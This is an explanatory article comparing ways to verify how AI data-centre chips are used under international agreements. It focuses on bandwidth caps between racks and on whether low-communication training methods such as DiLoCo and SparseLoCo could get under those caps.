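# Verifying how AI chips are used: interconnect limits, memory wipes, network taps and zero-knowledge proofs compared

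## What would a verifier need to know about a data centre's AI chips?

Compute verification means checking from outside what the owner of AI chips does with them. It is mainly intended for agreements between parties that distrust each other. For example, a state may be willing to hold back on AI if it can tell whether its rival is holding back too. The verifier usually checks a narrow claim by a company or government, such as that a certain data centre serves users and trains no new models, or that it runs only declared training.

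The prover runs the chips and makes the claim, and the verifier checks it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) had two such pairs in mind: a company facing its own government, and a country facing other governments or an international body. The second pair is much harder to satisfy. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designs for the worst version of it, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies to cheat, and the verifier is another such bloc hoping to use the inspection to steal models, code and data.

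Four mechanisms could work from outside the chips. An interconnect limit caps how much data per second may enter or leave a group of chips. A memory wipe overwrites everything a machine holds and proves to the verifier that nothing survived. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable so that another computer can later repeat, or replay, some of the recorded work and compare the results. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic certificate that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing else about the hidden inputs. Whether a verifier can use any of them to tell training from ordinary use depends on how the two differ inside a data centre.

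### One training step and one chat answer

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, while inference uses them unchanged to produce outputs such as a chatbot's answers. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and both start with a forward pass, in which the model takes in text and produces a prediction. The same chips can therefore do both, so a verifier can't tell what they are used for by counting them. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

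The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets of perhaps 72 chips connected by very fast links. Each rack connects to two networks. The backend network links the racks to each other, and the frontend network carries prompts, answers and model files between the racks and the outside.

In a training step, many copies of the model work in parallel, each on its own batch of text. Each copy runs a forward pass, compares its predictions with the words that came next, and then runs a backward pass, which computes how every weight should change to reduce the error. The result, called the gradient, has one number for each weight, so it is about as big as the model. The copies then pool their gradients over the backend network and all apply the same change. Without this exchange, they would become separate, worse-trained models.

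Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the size of the exchange for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, each copy must send about 1.3 terabytes and receive the same amount every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is roughly 260 gigabytes per second, sending and receiving combined.

Answering a chat prompt requires far less data to move between groups of chips than training does. The prompt arrives over the frontend network and goes to a group of chips that together hold one full copy of the model. They process the prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), then generate the answer one token at a time, without exchanging data with other copies of the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip group producing 10,000 tokens per second on each chip needs to move only about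 1.4 megabytes per second, since a token fits in two bytes. They also measured traffic between two machines with two chips each, which averaged about 1 gigabyte per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second during inference. The gap between training and inference is around 100,000 times in both the estimates and the measurements.

In practice, inference also moves data other than prompts and answers. A rack has to load the model before it can answer anything, and in the two-machine prototype, loading alone exceeded a limit of 1 megabyte per second that the chat traffic never approached. While processing a conversation, the model also stores intermediate results for every token (its "keys" and "values") in a KV cache, so that it need not reread the whole text for each new word. This cache is far larger than the text. Some operators process prompts on one set of chips and generate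 answers on another, so the cache has to travel between them, possibly over the backend network. An operator without that network could probably rearrange the work to keep each conversation within one rack or a small island of racks.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case. The model attempts tasks, which is inference, then a grader scores the attempts and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a developer could produce attempts on the 95% of its chips that are under verification and hide the other 5%. So even if a verifier establishes that every monitored chip is doing inference, some of those chips could still be helping to build a new model.

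### What the verifier has to account for

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into declared and undeclared uses of chips. For declared uses, the verifier needs to know that the models and outputs came from the work the prover described, and that this work has the properties the rule requires. For undeclared uses, it needs to know that the prover has accounted for all chip time in the known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. The four mechanisms address the known sites, while finding hidden ones is a task for chip tracing and intelligence work. The paper considers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips running for several months, which excludes a university laboratory or a gamer's computer.

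How much the verifier must learn about a known site depends on the rule. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, and argues that totals, such as the share of chip time spent on training, reveal too little. That makes sense for the rules Cankaya has in mind, which include allowing only approved models and banning certain uses of them. The verifier needs less information if the rule only bans large-scale training at the site. An interconnect limit applies to the amount and rate of traffic, not its content, and if the 100,000-fold gap holds up against a prover who is trying to close it, knowing the amount may be enough.

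### Commitments

When the verifier does need the content, it needs data that the prover wants to keep secret. Most proposals handle this with a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the data now so the parties can check it later.

Provers usually commit to data with a hash function, a public recipe that turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. Under the common recipe SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to run the recipe backwards, or to find two different files that give the same string. So the prover can hand over the string today and keep the file. If the verifier asks for the file next month, the prover has to produce the original, because an altered version would give a different string. If the data are short or predictable, the verifier could work them out early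 by hashing every likely value and looking for a match. To prevent this, the prover mixes a long random number into the data before hashing and reveals the number only when it hands over the file.

In a data centre, the "file" might be an hour of recorded traffic or a snapshot of a model's weights. Under Cankaya's design, the prover stores the readable records and the verifier receives only signed hashes of them. The verifier may later demand that a random selection of the records be checked in a secure environment. The commitment stops the prover from rewriting records after learning which ones the verifier has picked, but it does not show that the records are true.

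### An opponent who fears exposure

Checking a random selection takes much less work than checking everything, but it misses some violations. Whether that matters depends on how willing the cheat is to risk being caught. Cryptographers often assume an attacker who will try anything, any number of times. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell described a more cautious attacker, who cheats only if the cheating is likely to go unnoticed. Shavit and Cankaya both assume that a state in an AI agreement would behave this way, because it wants both the benefits of the agreement and the gains from breaking it.

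As Cankaya summarises the idea, such an adversary holds back when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a government would lose twenty times as much from exposure as it would gain from the violation, any chance of detection above 5% should be enough to deter it. A forbidden training run also gives the verifier many chances to detect it, because it occupies many chips for weeks or months and leaves traces in every hour of records, and the verifier needs to find only one of them. Shavit cites an arms control precedent in the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random.

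The assumption has two weaknesses. A prover can build a replica of the monitoring equipment, test attacks on it in private, and then use only the ones that worked every time. Cankaya raises the second weakness, which seems to me more serious. A verifier who finds a mismatch in the records can't tell from the mismatch alone what caused it.

An apparent violation could mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, the threat of exposure becomes a weaker deterrent, and if the verifier treats every glitch as a breach, the agreement will not last long. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The covert adversary model also does not describe a state that has decided to abandon the agreement openly, in which case monitoring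 can offer little more than early warning.

### From logs on the chip to devices on the cable

Under Shavit's 2023 proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights on the chip, and the owner would keep a transcript of each training run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check that the hash of each snapshot matched a declared run. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. Shavit acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the plan needed.

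Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Kulp and colleagues with introducing the interconnect limit in 2024 under the name "Fixed Set", meaning a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to connect to other groups. Several surveys followed in 2025. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising places to check, partly because frontier AI requires it. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, found workable approaches for some agreements but expected severe political difficulties with others, such as detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons. Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, from chip features and network taps to whistleblowers and spies. They thought states could eventually rely on these layers, but that the technical ones could probably be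 evaded until much more research was done.

Devices outside the chip are very practical because engineers can add them to existing data centres. Cankaya wants deployment in weeks or months, and would never trust a chip made by the other side, even after inspecting it.

Political interest grew in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China, according to Axios. Any slowdown that came out of them would need an inspection regime, which neither provides. Cankaya's June 2026 paper was written with slowdown agreements between rival states in mind.

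### Three yardsticks

The first measure of a mechanism is its training slowdown, the factor by which it lengthens forbidden training. A three-month run would take two and a half years at a factor of 10, and 250 years at a factor of 1,000. The second is inference overhead, the share of useful inference capacity that the mechanism uses up. Price also matters, and Cankaya expects that a retrofit must cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be acceptable. The third measure is the secrets that the two sides must exchange. The prover's secrets include model weights, users' conversations and algorithmic tricks, some of them short enough to fit on a page.

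A measure that slows forbidden training can also burden permitted training. Removing the backend network hampers every large training run, declared or not. That is the purpose at a site whose owner has promised to do only inference, but it would wreck the permitted work at a site allowed to train. There, the verifier has to leave the network in place and examine the computation instead, so the only burden on permitted training comes from the recording and checking.

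### Why 1,000 times?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. Slowing training in these data centres by a factor of about 1,000 has become a target in discussion of the plan. Some chips would escape monitoring and could still train at full speed. If they make up a share *u* of all compute, and the mechanisms slow training on the rest by a factor *s*, the fraction of total capacity left for forbidden training is *u* + (1 − *u*)/*s*.

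| Slowdown on monitored chips | Capacity left if 0.1% is unmonitored | Capacity left if 1.4% is unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| 100 times | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 times | 0.11% | 1.41% |

If 0.1% of chips are unmonitored, a mechanism that cuts forbidden training on the monitored chips by a factor of 1,000 leaves as much there as on the unmonitored ones. Even a perfect mechanism could then only halve the remaining total, which is the argument for stopping at 1,000.

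The 0.1% is optimistic, though, because it is the low end of an estimate for one country. A passage of Plan A quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share a competent Chinese diversion effort could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. In *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two governments trace 98.5% of existing chips, and 1.5% may be hidden. If 1.5% is hidden, a 100-fold slowdown already provides most of the benefit.

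Past smuggling provides a rough check on the optimistic figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. Worldwide sales had by then reached about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the smuggled chips were about 3% of the total, or thirty times the optimistic figure. The check is rough because chips that evaded export controls might not evade treaty inspectors, and the same number of chips would be a smaller share of a larger future stock.

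The table also overstates what a cheat could do with monitored chips, because it assumes that one party can misuse all of them worldwide. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China held about a tenth of the compute sold. For a country in that position, hidden chips worth 0.1% of the world's compute would be 1% of its own, and its hidden and monitored chips would contribute equally at a slowdown of about 100 times. If monitored and hidden chips can work together, the table instead understates the cheat's capacity, because it simply adds the two sources. A hidden cluster that receives millions of scored attempts from monitored inference chips can train more than its size suggests.

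## How far do bandwidth limits between racks slow training?

An interconnect limit takes two steps. Engineers first disconnect or throttle the backend network so that racks can't use it to exchange gradients. Then they cap bandwidth on the frontend network, leaving enough for prompts and answers but far too little for gradients. The chips inside a rack keep their fast links, so a model that fits in one rack runs much as before. The device that enforces the cap only has to count bytes, so the prover may encrypt all the traffic.

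This method imposes Kulp and colleagues' "fixed set" on existing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips grouped this way. They reviewed several ways to classify what chips are doing and found this one especially promising. It needs physical access to the site and small changes to existing equipment, but no access to the prover's code. Scher and Thiergart also calculated tentative limits from theory, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin then set out to test on real chips.

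### Why unplugging the backend is not enough

Operators normally keep heavy training traffic off the frontend network. For example, the cloud company CoreWeave tells customers in *What are the bandwidth limits per instance or public IP* to use the dedicated interconnect rather than standard Ethernet for training across several machines. This advice does not show that removing the dedicated cables would be enough to limit training.

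The frontend is slower than the backend but can still carry a lot of data. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second, since a byte is eight bits. According to SemiAnalysis' *100000 H100 Clusters*, small clusters of Nvidia's H100 chips generally give every chip a connection of that speed, which would come to 3.6 terabytes per second for 72 chips. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists speeds of 100 to 800 gigabits per second for the links between racks in current AI data centres. If a rack lost its whole backend and kept a single 400-gigabit frontend link, it could still send a trillion bytes in 20 seconds. For a model with a trillion weights and a training step of ten seconds, that would roughly double the length of the run. With several such links per rack, training might hardly slow down.

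### From bytes to days

The frontend cap can go much lower. A busy 72-chip rack serving DeepSeek-R1, for example, needs about 1.4 megabytes per second to send its answers. If the verifier capped the rack at that rate, sending one 1.3-terabyte gradient would take about eleven days.

A real cap has to be looser, since it must also leave room for prompts, encryption and the formatting around each message. Suppose it is 10 megabytes per second, and the cheat trains a model with a trillion weights but stores each number of the update in one byte. Each update is then 10¹² bytes, and sending it at 10⁷ bytes per second takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Ten thousand training steps that normally take ten seconds each, or 28 hours in total, would take about 32 years under the cap.

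| Cap per rack, each way | Time to send a trillion bytes | Slowdown if a step takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB per second | 2.2 hours | 800 times |
| 10 MB per second | 28 hours | 10,000 times |
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 100,000 times |
| 100 KB per second | 116 days | 1,000,000 times |

The loosest and tightest of these caps, both from published proposals, differ by a factor of more than a thousand because they rest on different measures of what inference needs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* bases its cap of 100 kilobytes per second on Google's reported traffic, 480 trillion tokens a month, divided among roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. That gives about 6,000 tokens per second for a rack of 100 chips, or 20 kilobytes per second (the post mistakenly says 12 billion tokens). But this is an average over the whole fleet, presumably including chips that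 were training models or standing idle. The busy rack in the DeepSeek example produces 720,000 tokens per second, and a cap of 100 kilobytes per second would cut its output to a fourteenth of that.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes the cap of 125 megabytes (one gigabit) per second. It is a design brief by Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology. The brief starts from the most prompt text that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could read, about 450,000 tokens per second. That comes to 5 or 6 megabytes per second, with a generous allowance for packaging. If the prompts consist largely of images, the figure rises to between 30 and 60 megabytes per second, and the proposed cap is about twice the top of that range. Lucid Computing has not built the system, and an AI research tool produced the calculations. The estimates are therefore untested and fairly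 rough, but they do start from the busiest rack, which is the one a cap would hurt.

The slowdowns in the table assume that one rack holds one copy of the model, which is about right for a trillion weights. Lucid Computing estimates that training needs 8 to 16 bytes of memory per weight to store the weights, gradients and running averages. A trillion weights therefore need 8 to 16 terabytes, and a GB200 rack has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. A larger model has to spread over several racks, and each then sends only its share of the gradient, but training is still very slow. For a model of 60 trillion weights, which the brief takes to be ten times the size of the current frontier, one copy fills at least 36 racks. Each rack must still move 3.3 terabytes per step, which takes over seven hours at 125 megabytes per second, while the computing takes nine seconds. Sending the gradients alone slows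 the run by a factor of about 2,900, and the racks also have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token.

A more important assumption is that the copies exchange a full update after every step. The cheat can exchange updates less often by putting more text into each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves the model little. It can also use a method such as DiLoCo, in which copies train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With a cap of 10 megabytes per second, a cheat training a trillion-weight model must cut its traffic tenfold to reduce the slowdown to the target of 1,000. With a cap of 125 megabytes per second, the slowdown is below the target even if the cheat doesn't cut traffic.

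A bandwidth cap at the edge of a rack, however tight, does not affect training inside the rack. Lucid Computing's example of a frontier training run takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, which one GB200 rack working alone would need about 110 years to complete. The cap therefore hinders the training of one very large model, but a site with a thousand isolated racks could still train a thousand small models at full speed or test a thousand research ideas.

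### The experiment of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their two-machine test on four Nvidia A100 chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each machine stood in for a rack, and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet cable joined them. The forbidden work was training Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and a 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral, a language model that sends each token through only some of its weights. Both training runs divided the model among all four chips, so the machines had to fetch weights from each other as well as pool gradients. The permitted work was generating text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second videos with Wan2.2.

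The two training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, more than the 1 gigabyte per second in the headline comparison. Among the permitted jobs, image generation needed the most bandwidth, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second at a rate of one image every two seconds. Video needed less because each clip takes so long to compute that the machine rarely has anything to send. Training used 3,000 to 4,000 times as much bandwidth as the image peaks, a much narrower gap than the 100,000-fold one for text.

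Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second between machines. That is too low for a production rack, whose text traffic they estimate at 1.4 megabytes per second. Their machines had two chips each, so the same allowance per chip would give a 72-chip rack 36 megabytes per second. A trillion-byte update would then take almost eight hours to send, making ten-second training steps about 2,800 times slower. They recommend setting the limit according to the kind of inference a cluster does, and suggest that the prover and verifier negotiate a different limit if the prover can show that it needs one.

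They report no training run under an enforced limit. They say that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would keep the runs from finishing in reasonable time, and the measured rates support this, since the same traffic would take at least 2,000 times as long. But this calculation assumes that the training method stays the same, and someone trying to cheat would change it.

The paper acknowledges many weaknesses in its monitoring program. The program runs on the prover's own machines, so the prover controls every number it reports, and an average developer could fake them. It monitors the main network card and the connections inside each machine, but not management networks or additional network cards. It also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheating prover could exchange data between readings. A second alarm, triggered at 2 gigabytes per hour, is meant to catch this. A prover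 who stayed just below that limit could still send a full gradient for the 8-billion-weight model, at two bytes per number, once every eight hours.

The tiny cluster seems to be the most serious weakness in applying these results to a large data centre. All the models fitted on one or two chips, while a production service may spread a model over dozens, and the tests didn't use the KV cache. The experiment therefore shows that the simplest kind of inference needs very little bandwidth, but not whether a commercial service would stay within the limit.

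### An alarm or a cap

The experiment tested an alarm, a program that let all traffic through and raised an alert when the rate or the hourly total crossed a threshold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install simple monitoring software in a couple of person-weeks. But an alarm does not slow training. It works only if the prover fears the consequences of setting it off and the alert reaches the verifier.

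An enforced cap holds data back once the rack has used up its allowance, so training becomes very slow whether or not anyone is monitoring it. The 15-second interval between readings also stops mattering, because no extra data can pass between them. When legitimate traffic surges, a cap makes users wait, whereas an alarm leads to a false accusation. To reduce the waiting, Lucid Computing would average the traffic over a minute. With a limit of 10 megabytes per second, 600 megabytes could then pass in one burst, as long as the rack sent nothing more for the rest of the minute. This doesn't help a cheater, because the total allowed per day is the same.

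Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that a 2026 prototype from Amodo Design, an engineering company, enforces a bandwidth cap on each tray, one of the computers that slide into a rack. It does this with a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network processor that takes over networking jobs from a machine's main processor. In its work on traffic hashing, Amodo Design notes that Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU supports links of 400 gigabits per second and BlueField-4 supports 800, so equipment already on sale can handle the fastest links in common use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's project ran at the same time as Amodo's, but their training runs did not pass through its limiter. Together, the projects show that training uses far more bandwidth than simple inference and that engineers can throttle a tray with ordinary parts. Nobody has yet timed a training run behind the limiter.

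Whoever programs the DPU sets the cap, so a prover and verifier who distrust each other will argue about who should program it. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could install its own limiter in series on the same cable. The lower of the two caps would then apply, and neither side could raise it alone. This is easier with a limiter than with most verification equipment because a limiter doesn't have to read or store the data.

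A cap also limits only the traffic on cables that run through it. One undeclared link running at 400 gigabits per second would carry 5,000 times as much as a cap of 10 megabytes per second allows. The Lucid Computing design therefore includes cameras, locked enclosures and spot inspections, and inspectors would open the machines at least once to look for hidden network parts, especially wireless ones.

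### What inference loses

A bandwidth limit most obviously slows the loading of a model. DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a rack limited to 10 megabytes per second would need almost 19 hours to receive it. Operators would not accept a scheme that made them wait that long after every restart or change of model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin offer several fixes. The verifier could judge traffic by its total over a long period, make an exception for rare bursts, or keep approved models on a trusted server that can send them at full speed. An exception for bursts looks risky, since a gradient is about as big as a model and a device that only counts bytes can't tell them apart. The direction of the traffic could help distinguish them, because a rack that is loading a model only receives data. The trusted server takes more work, but it doesn't create a loophole in the limit.

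Moving a conversation's KV cache between racks becomes impractical. Llama 2 70B, the text model in the experiment, stores about 330 kilobytes in its KV cache for every token, compared with two bytes for the token itself. The cache for a conversation that fills the model's 4,096-token window takes up 1.3 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to transfer at 10 megabytes per second even if the rack transferred nothing else. If a conversation has to move, the new rack can rebuild the cache from the text, which takes some chip time.

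Lucid Computing's design adds a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, so that racks training a model together cannot reliably pass intermediate results to the right partner. A user's second message would therefore probably reach a rack that has not seen the first, and that rack would have to read the whole conversation again. Web searches and code execution would have to move to machines outside the racks, and each result would come back as a new request. The brief calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers and says that the effect of random routing on performance still needs research.

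Images and video are harder to judge, because the experiment tested only their output. If a 72-chip rack made images at the same rate per chip as the four A100s, its output could peak at about 13 megabytes per second, or higher with newer, faster chips. Input may be the bigger problem, because a compressed high-definition video stream needs roughly 5 megabits per second, so a rack capped at 10 megabytes per second could receive only 16 streams at once. That would rule out most services in which a model processes live camera video or operates a computer using a video feed of its screen.

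The verifier could respond with a generous cap on incoming data and a strict one on outgoing data. Racks that pool gradients must send data as well as receive it, so the strict cap would still slow them. But the generous incoming cap would help a cheat who trains on a hidden cluster and uses the monitored racks to produce attempts for reinforcement learning. At 125 megabytes per second, that cheat could send each rack a new trillion-weight model every 2.2 hours.

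Bandwidth limits between racks work worst for models too big for one rack. In Lucid Computing's figures for a very large model, the intermediate results for a single token take about 32 kilobytes. Two racks that shared such a model and generated 100,000 tokens per second would pass more than 3 gigabytes per second between them, as much as the training runs in the experiment, so counting bytes would not distinguish the two uses. The brief estimates that a present-day frontier model, at 6 trillion weights and one byte per weight, leaves about half of a GB200 rack's fast memory free, so this may not matter yet. If models outgrow the rack, the verifier will have to apply the limit around groups of two or more racks, and any training run that fits inside a group can run at full speed.

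## Can training with little communication get under the limits?

In standard training, the copies of a model exchange a full update after every step. Over several years, researchers have developed methods that make these exchanges less frequent and the updates smaller, mostly so that developers can link distant data centres or pool machines over the internet. In the best published results, combining the two cuts traffic by a factor of about a thousand, so a bandwidth cap would restrict this kind of training much less.

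### Rarer exchanges

DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, is the best-known method. Every copy of the model starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own text for a set number of steps, say 100. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. This difference captures 100 steps of learning but contains only as many numbers as one gradient. The copies average their differences, apply the average to the shared starting weights (with some momentum from earlier rounds), and begin again.

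DiLoCo cuts total traffic a hundredfold in this example, but each exchange is still one large burst. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to spread the burst out. The replicas exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule, keep training while the data travel, and store each number of the update in four bits. In a test with 1 billion weights and 250 billion tokens, this cut the data exchanged from 4,418 terabytes to 11. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.45 either way. A simulation in the paper suggests that links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second would keep the chips busy 95% of the time for models of up to 100 billion weights. Lucid Computing proposes a cap of 1 gigabit per second, the bottom of that range.

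Most of these experiments used only two replicas. In a later Google project, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), eight replicas matched standard training on models of up to 9 billion weights, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that using two or more replicas raised the loss at most model sizes, but that two replicas did better than standard training above several billion weights. Larger models seem to tolerate the method better, which makes a verifier's job harder.

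### Smaller updates

A replica can also leave out most of its update. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes SparseLoCo, which divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the largest few from each block, rounded to two bits. The replica stores what it did not send and adds it to the next update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

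In a test on a model with 512 million weights, eight replicas synchronised every 15 steps and reached a loss of 2.70, against 2.69 for standard training. Each replica produced 163 updates of 17 megabytes, or 2.8 gigabytes in total. Standard training produced 2,445 gradients of about a gigabyte each, roughly 900 times more data.

However, the savings from rare exchanges and small updates do not simply multiply, because when replicas train alone for longer, more of their changes matter and have to be sent. With an exchange every 100 steps, the best eight-replica run sent a quarter of all the numbers and still ended at a loss of 2.82.

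Adding replicas made the results worse. With 32 replicas and the same 100 steps, the best loss was 3.02. A model with 178 million weights reached 2.91 by standard training with about an eighth of the computation, so the 32-replica run effectively wasted more than seven-eighths of its work. But that run was very short, with at most two dozen exchanges, and a long one might do better.

### Covenant-72B

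The most relevant case for a large data centre is a model with 72 billion weights, trained over the internet by participants who earned rewards through a blockchain. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens using SparseLoCo. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps and sent 64 numbers from each block of 4,096. Each number took two bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block. That averages 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, a 146-fold compression.

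The participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, each exchange took 8.3 minutes, although the model had only 10 billion weights.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test (67.1% against 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, because the data and training recipes differ. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so three years of better recipes could be hiding a loss of quality from the slow links. Measuring any such loss would require training the same model on the same text in the ordinary way, which Sarfi and colleagues say is too expensive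 to be practical.

### A trillion weights under a cap

Suppose a cheat uses Covenant-72B's settings to train a model with a trillion weights, one replica per rack, under a cap of 10 megabytes per second. If a step takes ten seconds, the rack computes for five minutes between exchanges. A full update at 32 bits per weight is 4 terabytes, and compressing it 146 times leaves 27 gigabytes, which takes about 46 minutes to send. Five minutes of training therefore takes 51 minutes, a slowdown of about 10. In general,

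slowdown = 1 + (update size ÷ cap) ÷ (steps between exchanges × time per step).

The table compares this with exchanging a full update after every step, at one byte per weight. The last column applies if each rack must also receive the updates from 19 others, as the participants in Covenant-72B did.

| Cap per rack, each way | Full update every step | Covenant-72B settings, sending only | Covenant-72B settings, receiving 19 updates |
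|---|---|---|---|
| 125 MB per second | 800 times | 1.7 times | 15 times |
| 10 MB per second | 10,000 times | 10 times | 175 times |
| 1 MB per second | 100,000 times | 92 times | 1,700 times |
| 100 KB per second | 1,000,000 times | 910 times | 17,000 times |

If only sending matters, even the tightest cap falls slightly short of the 1,000-fold target, and the loosest hardly slows the run. Continuing to train while data is being sent would not help a cheat much at low bandwidth. At 10 megabytes per second, it could save at most five of the 51 minutes. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports negligible gains from this overlap on slow links. It also reports that training a model with 1.5 billion weights became unstable and failed when a five-step overlap was added without the staggered schedule.

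### Why the real slowdown may be larger

The tenfold figure leaves out incoming traffic. Nineteen updates of 27 gigabytes take more than 14 hours to arrive at 10 megabytes per second, and the wait grows with every replica. (Covenant-72B's own figures are puzzling here. Its 19 incoming updates come to about 37 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes at the reported limit of 500 megabits per second, not 70 seconds. The numbers would fit if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips.)

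A central server could instead average the updates and send each rack a single result, so the wait would no longer grow with the number of replicas. But each replica sends values for a different set of weights, so the average covers more weights than any one update. With hundreds of replicas, it could be nearly a full update. At one byte per weight, a full update takes 28 hours to arrive and makes training more than 300 times slower. A verifier who raises the incoming cap to allow images and video would give up much of this protection.

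The number of replicas is also a problem for the cheat. Lucid Computing's example of a frontier run would take one rack 110 years. Finishing it in three months would take around 440 racks with no slowdown, or 4,400 with a tenfold slowdown. Covenant-72B averaged 17 contributing replicas, and SparseLoCo's results were already getting worse as the number of replicas rose from 8 to 32. So a cheat with thousands of racks would probably lose much of their work to poor averaging, in addition to the time lost waiting.

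Nobody has tested these methods near the frontier. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly a two-thousandth of the number in Lucid Computing's example. For models too big for one rack, researchers are also shrinking the intermediate results that racks send each other. *Agora* (2026), a system for training over the internet, compresses them about a hundredfold, and its replicas average only a small fraction of their weights at a time.

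### The DiLoCo test on four chips

In one run of their experiment, Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo to train Llama 3.1 8B on the two machines, synchronising every 500 steps. This cut the traffic between the machines from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their alarm still detected the run, because the exchanges appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the threshold of 1 megabyte per second.

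That result is little evidence of how training would fare under an enforced cap, which would turn the spikes into long waits. At 1 megabyte per second, the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take up to 28 hours to transfer. The standard run moved its 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes per second, so it must have lasted around an hour and a half. The cap would make the DiLoCo run up to 20 times as long, compared with at least 2,000 times for the standard method.

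The test also used plain DiLoCo. Compression like Covenant-72B's would shrink the 100 gigabytes to about one, which could be sent in about 15 minutes. SparseLoCo's results suggest that combining such heavy compression with exchanges only every 500 steps would make the model worse, but the test did not measure by how much. The conclusion that interconnect limits withstand DiLoCo seems to me too strong for anything beyond the alarm and the version of DiLoCo tested.

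### Rahman's simulation

The best available estimate for hundreds or thousands of replicas comes from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which examines whether a developer could train a large model within two years on many small clusters linked by ordinary internet connections. Each cluster has the computing power of at most 16 H100 chips, which keeps it below the registration threshold of a proposed treaty.

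The simulation multiplies several efficiency losses together. Rare synchronisation wastes 2% to 10% of the computation, and compressing updates 150-fold wastes about 1%. Averaging many replicas usually wastes the most, leaving 15% to 90% of the work useful. Rahman then searches for the cheapest set of chips that reaches 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for safety evaluations.

| Connection per cluster | In megabytes per second | Clusters needed | Hardware cost |
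|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 125 | 16 | $13 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 12.5 | 34 | $31 million |
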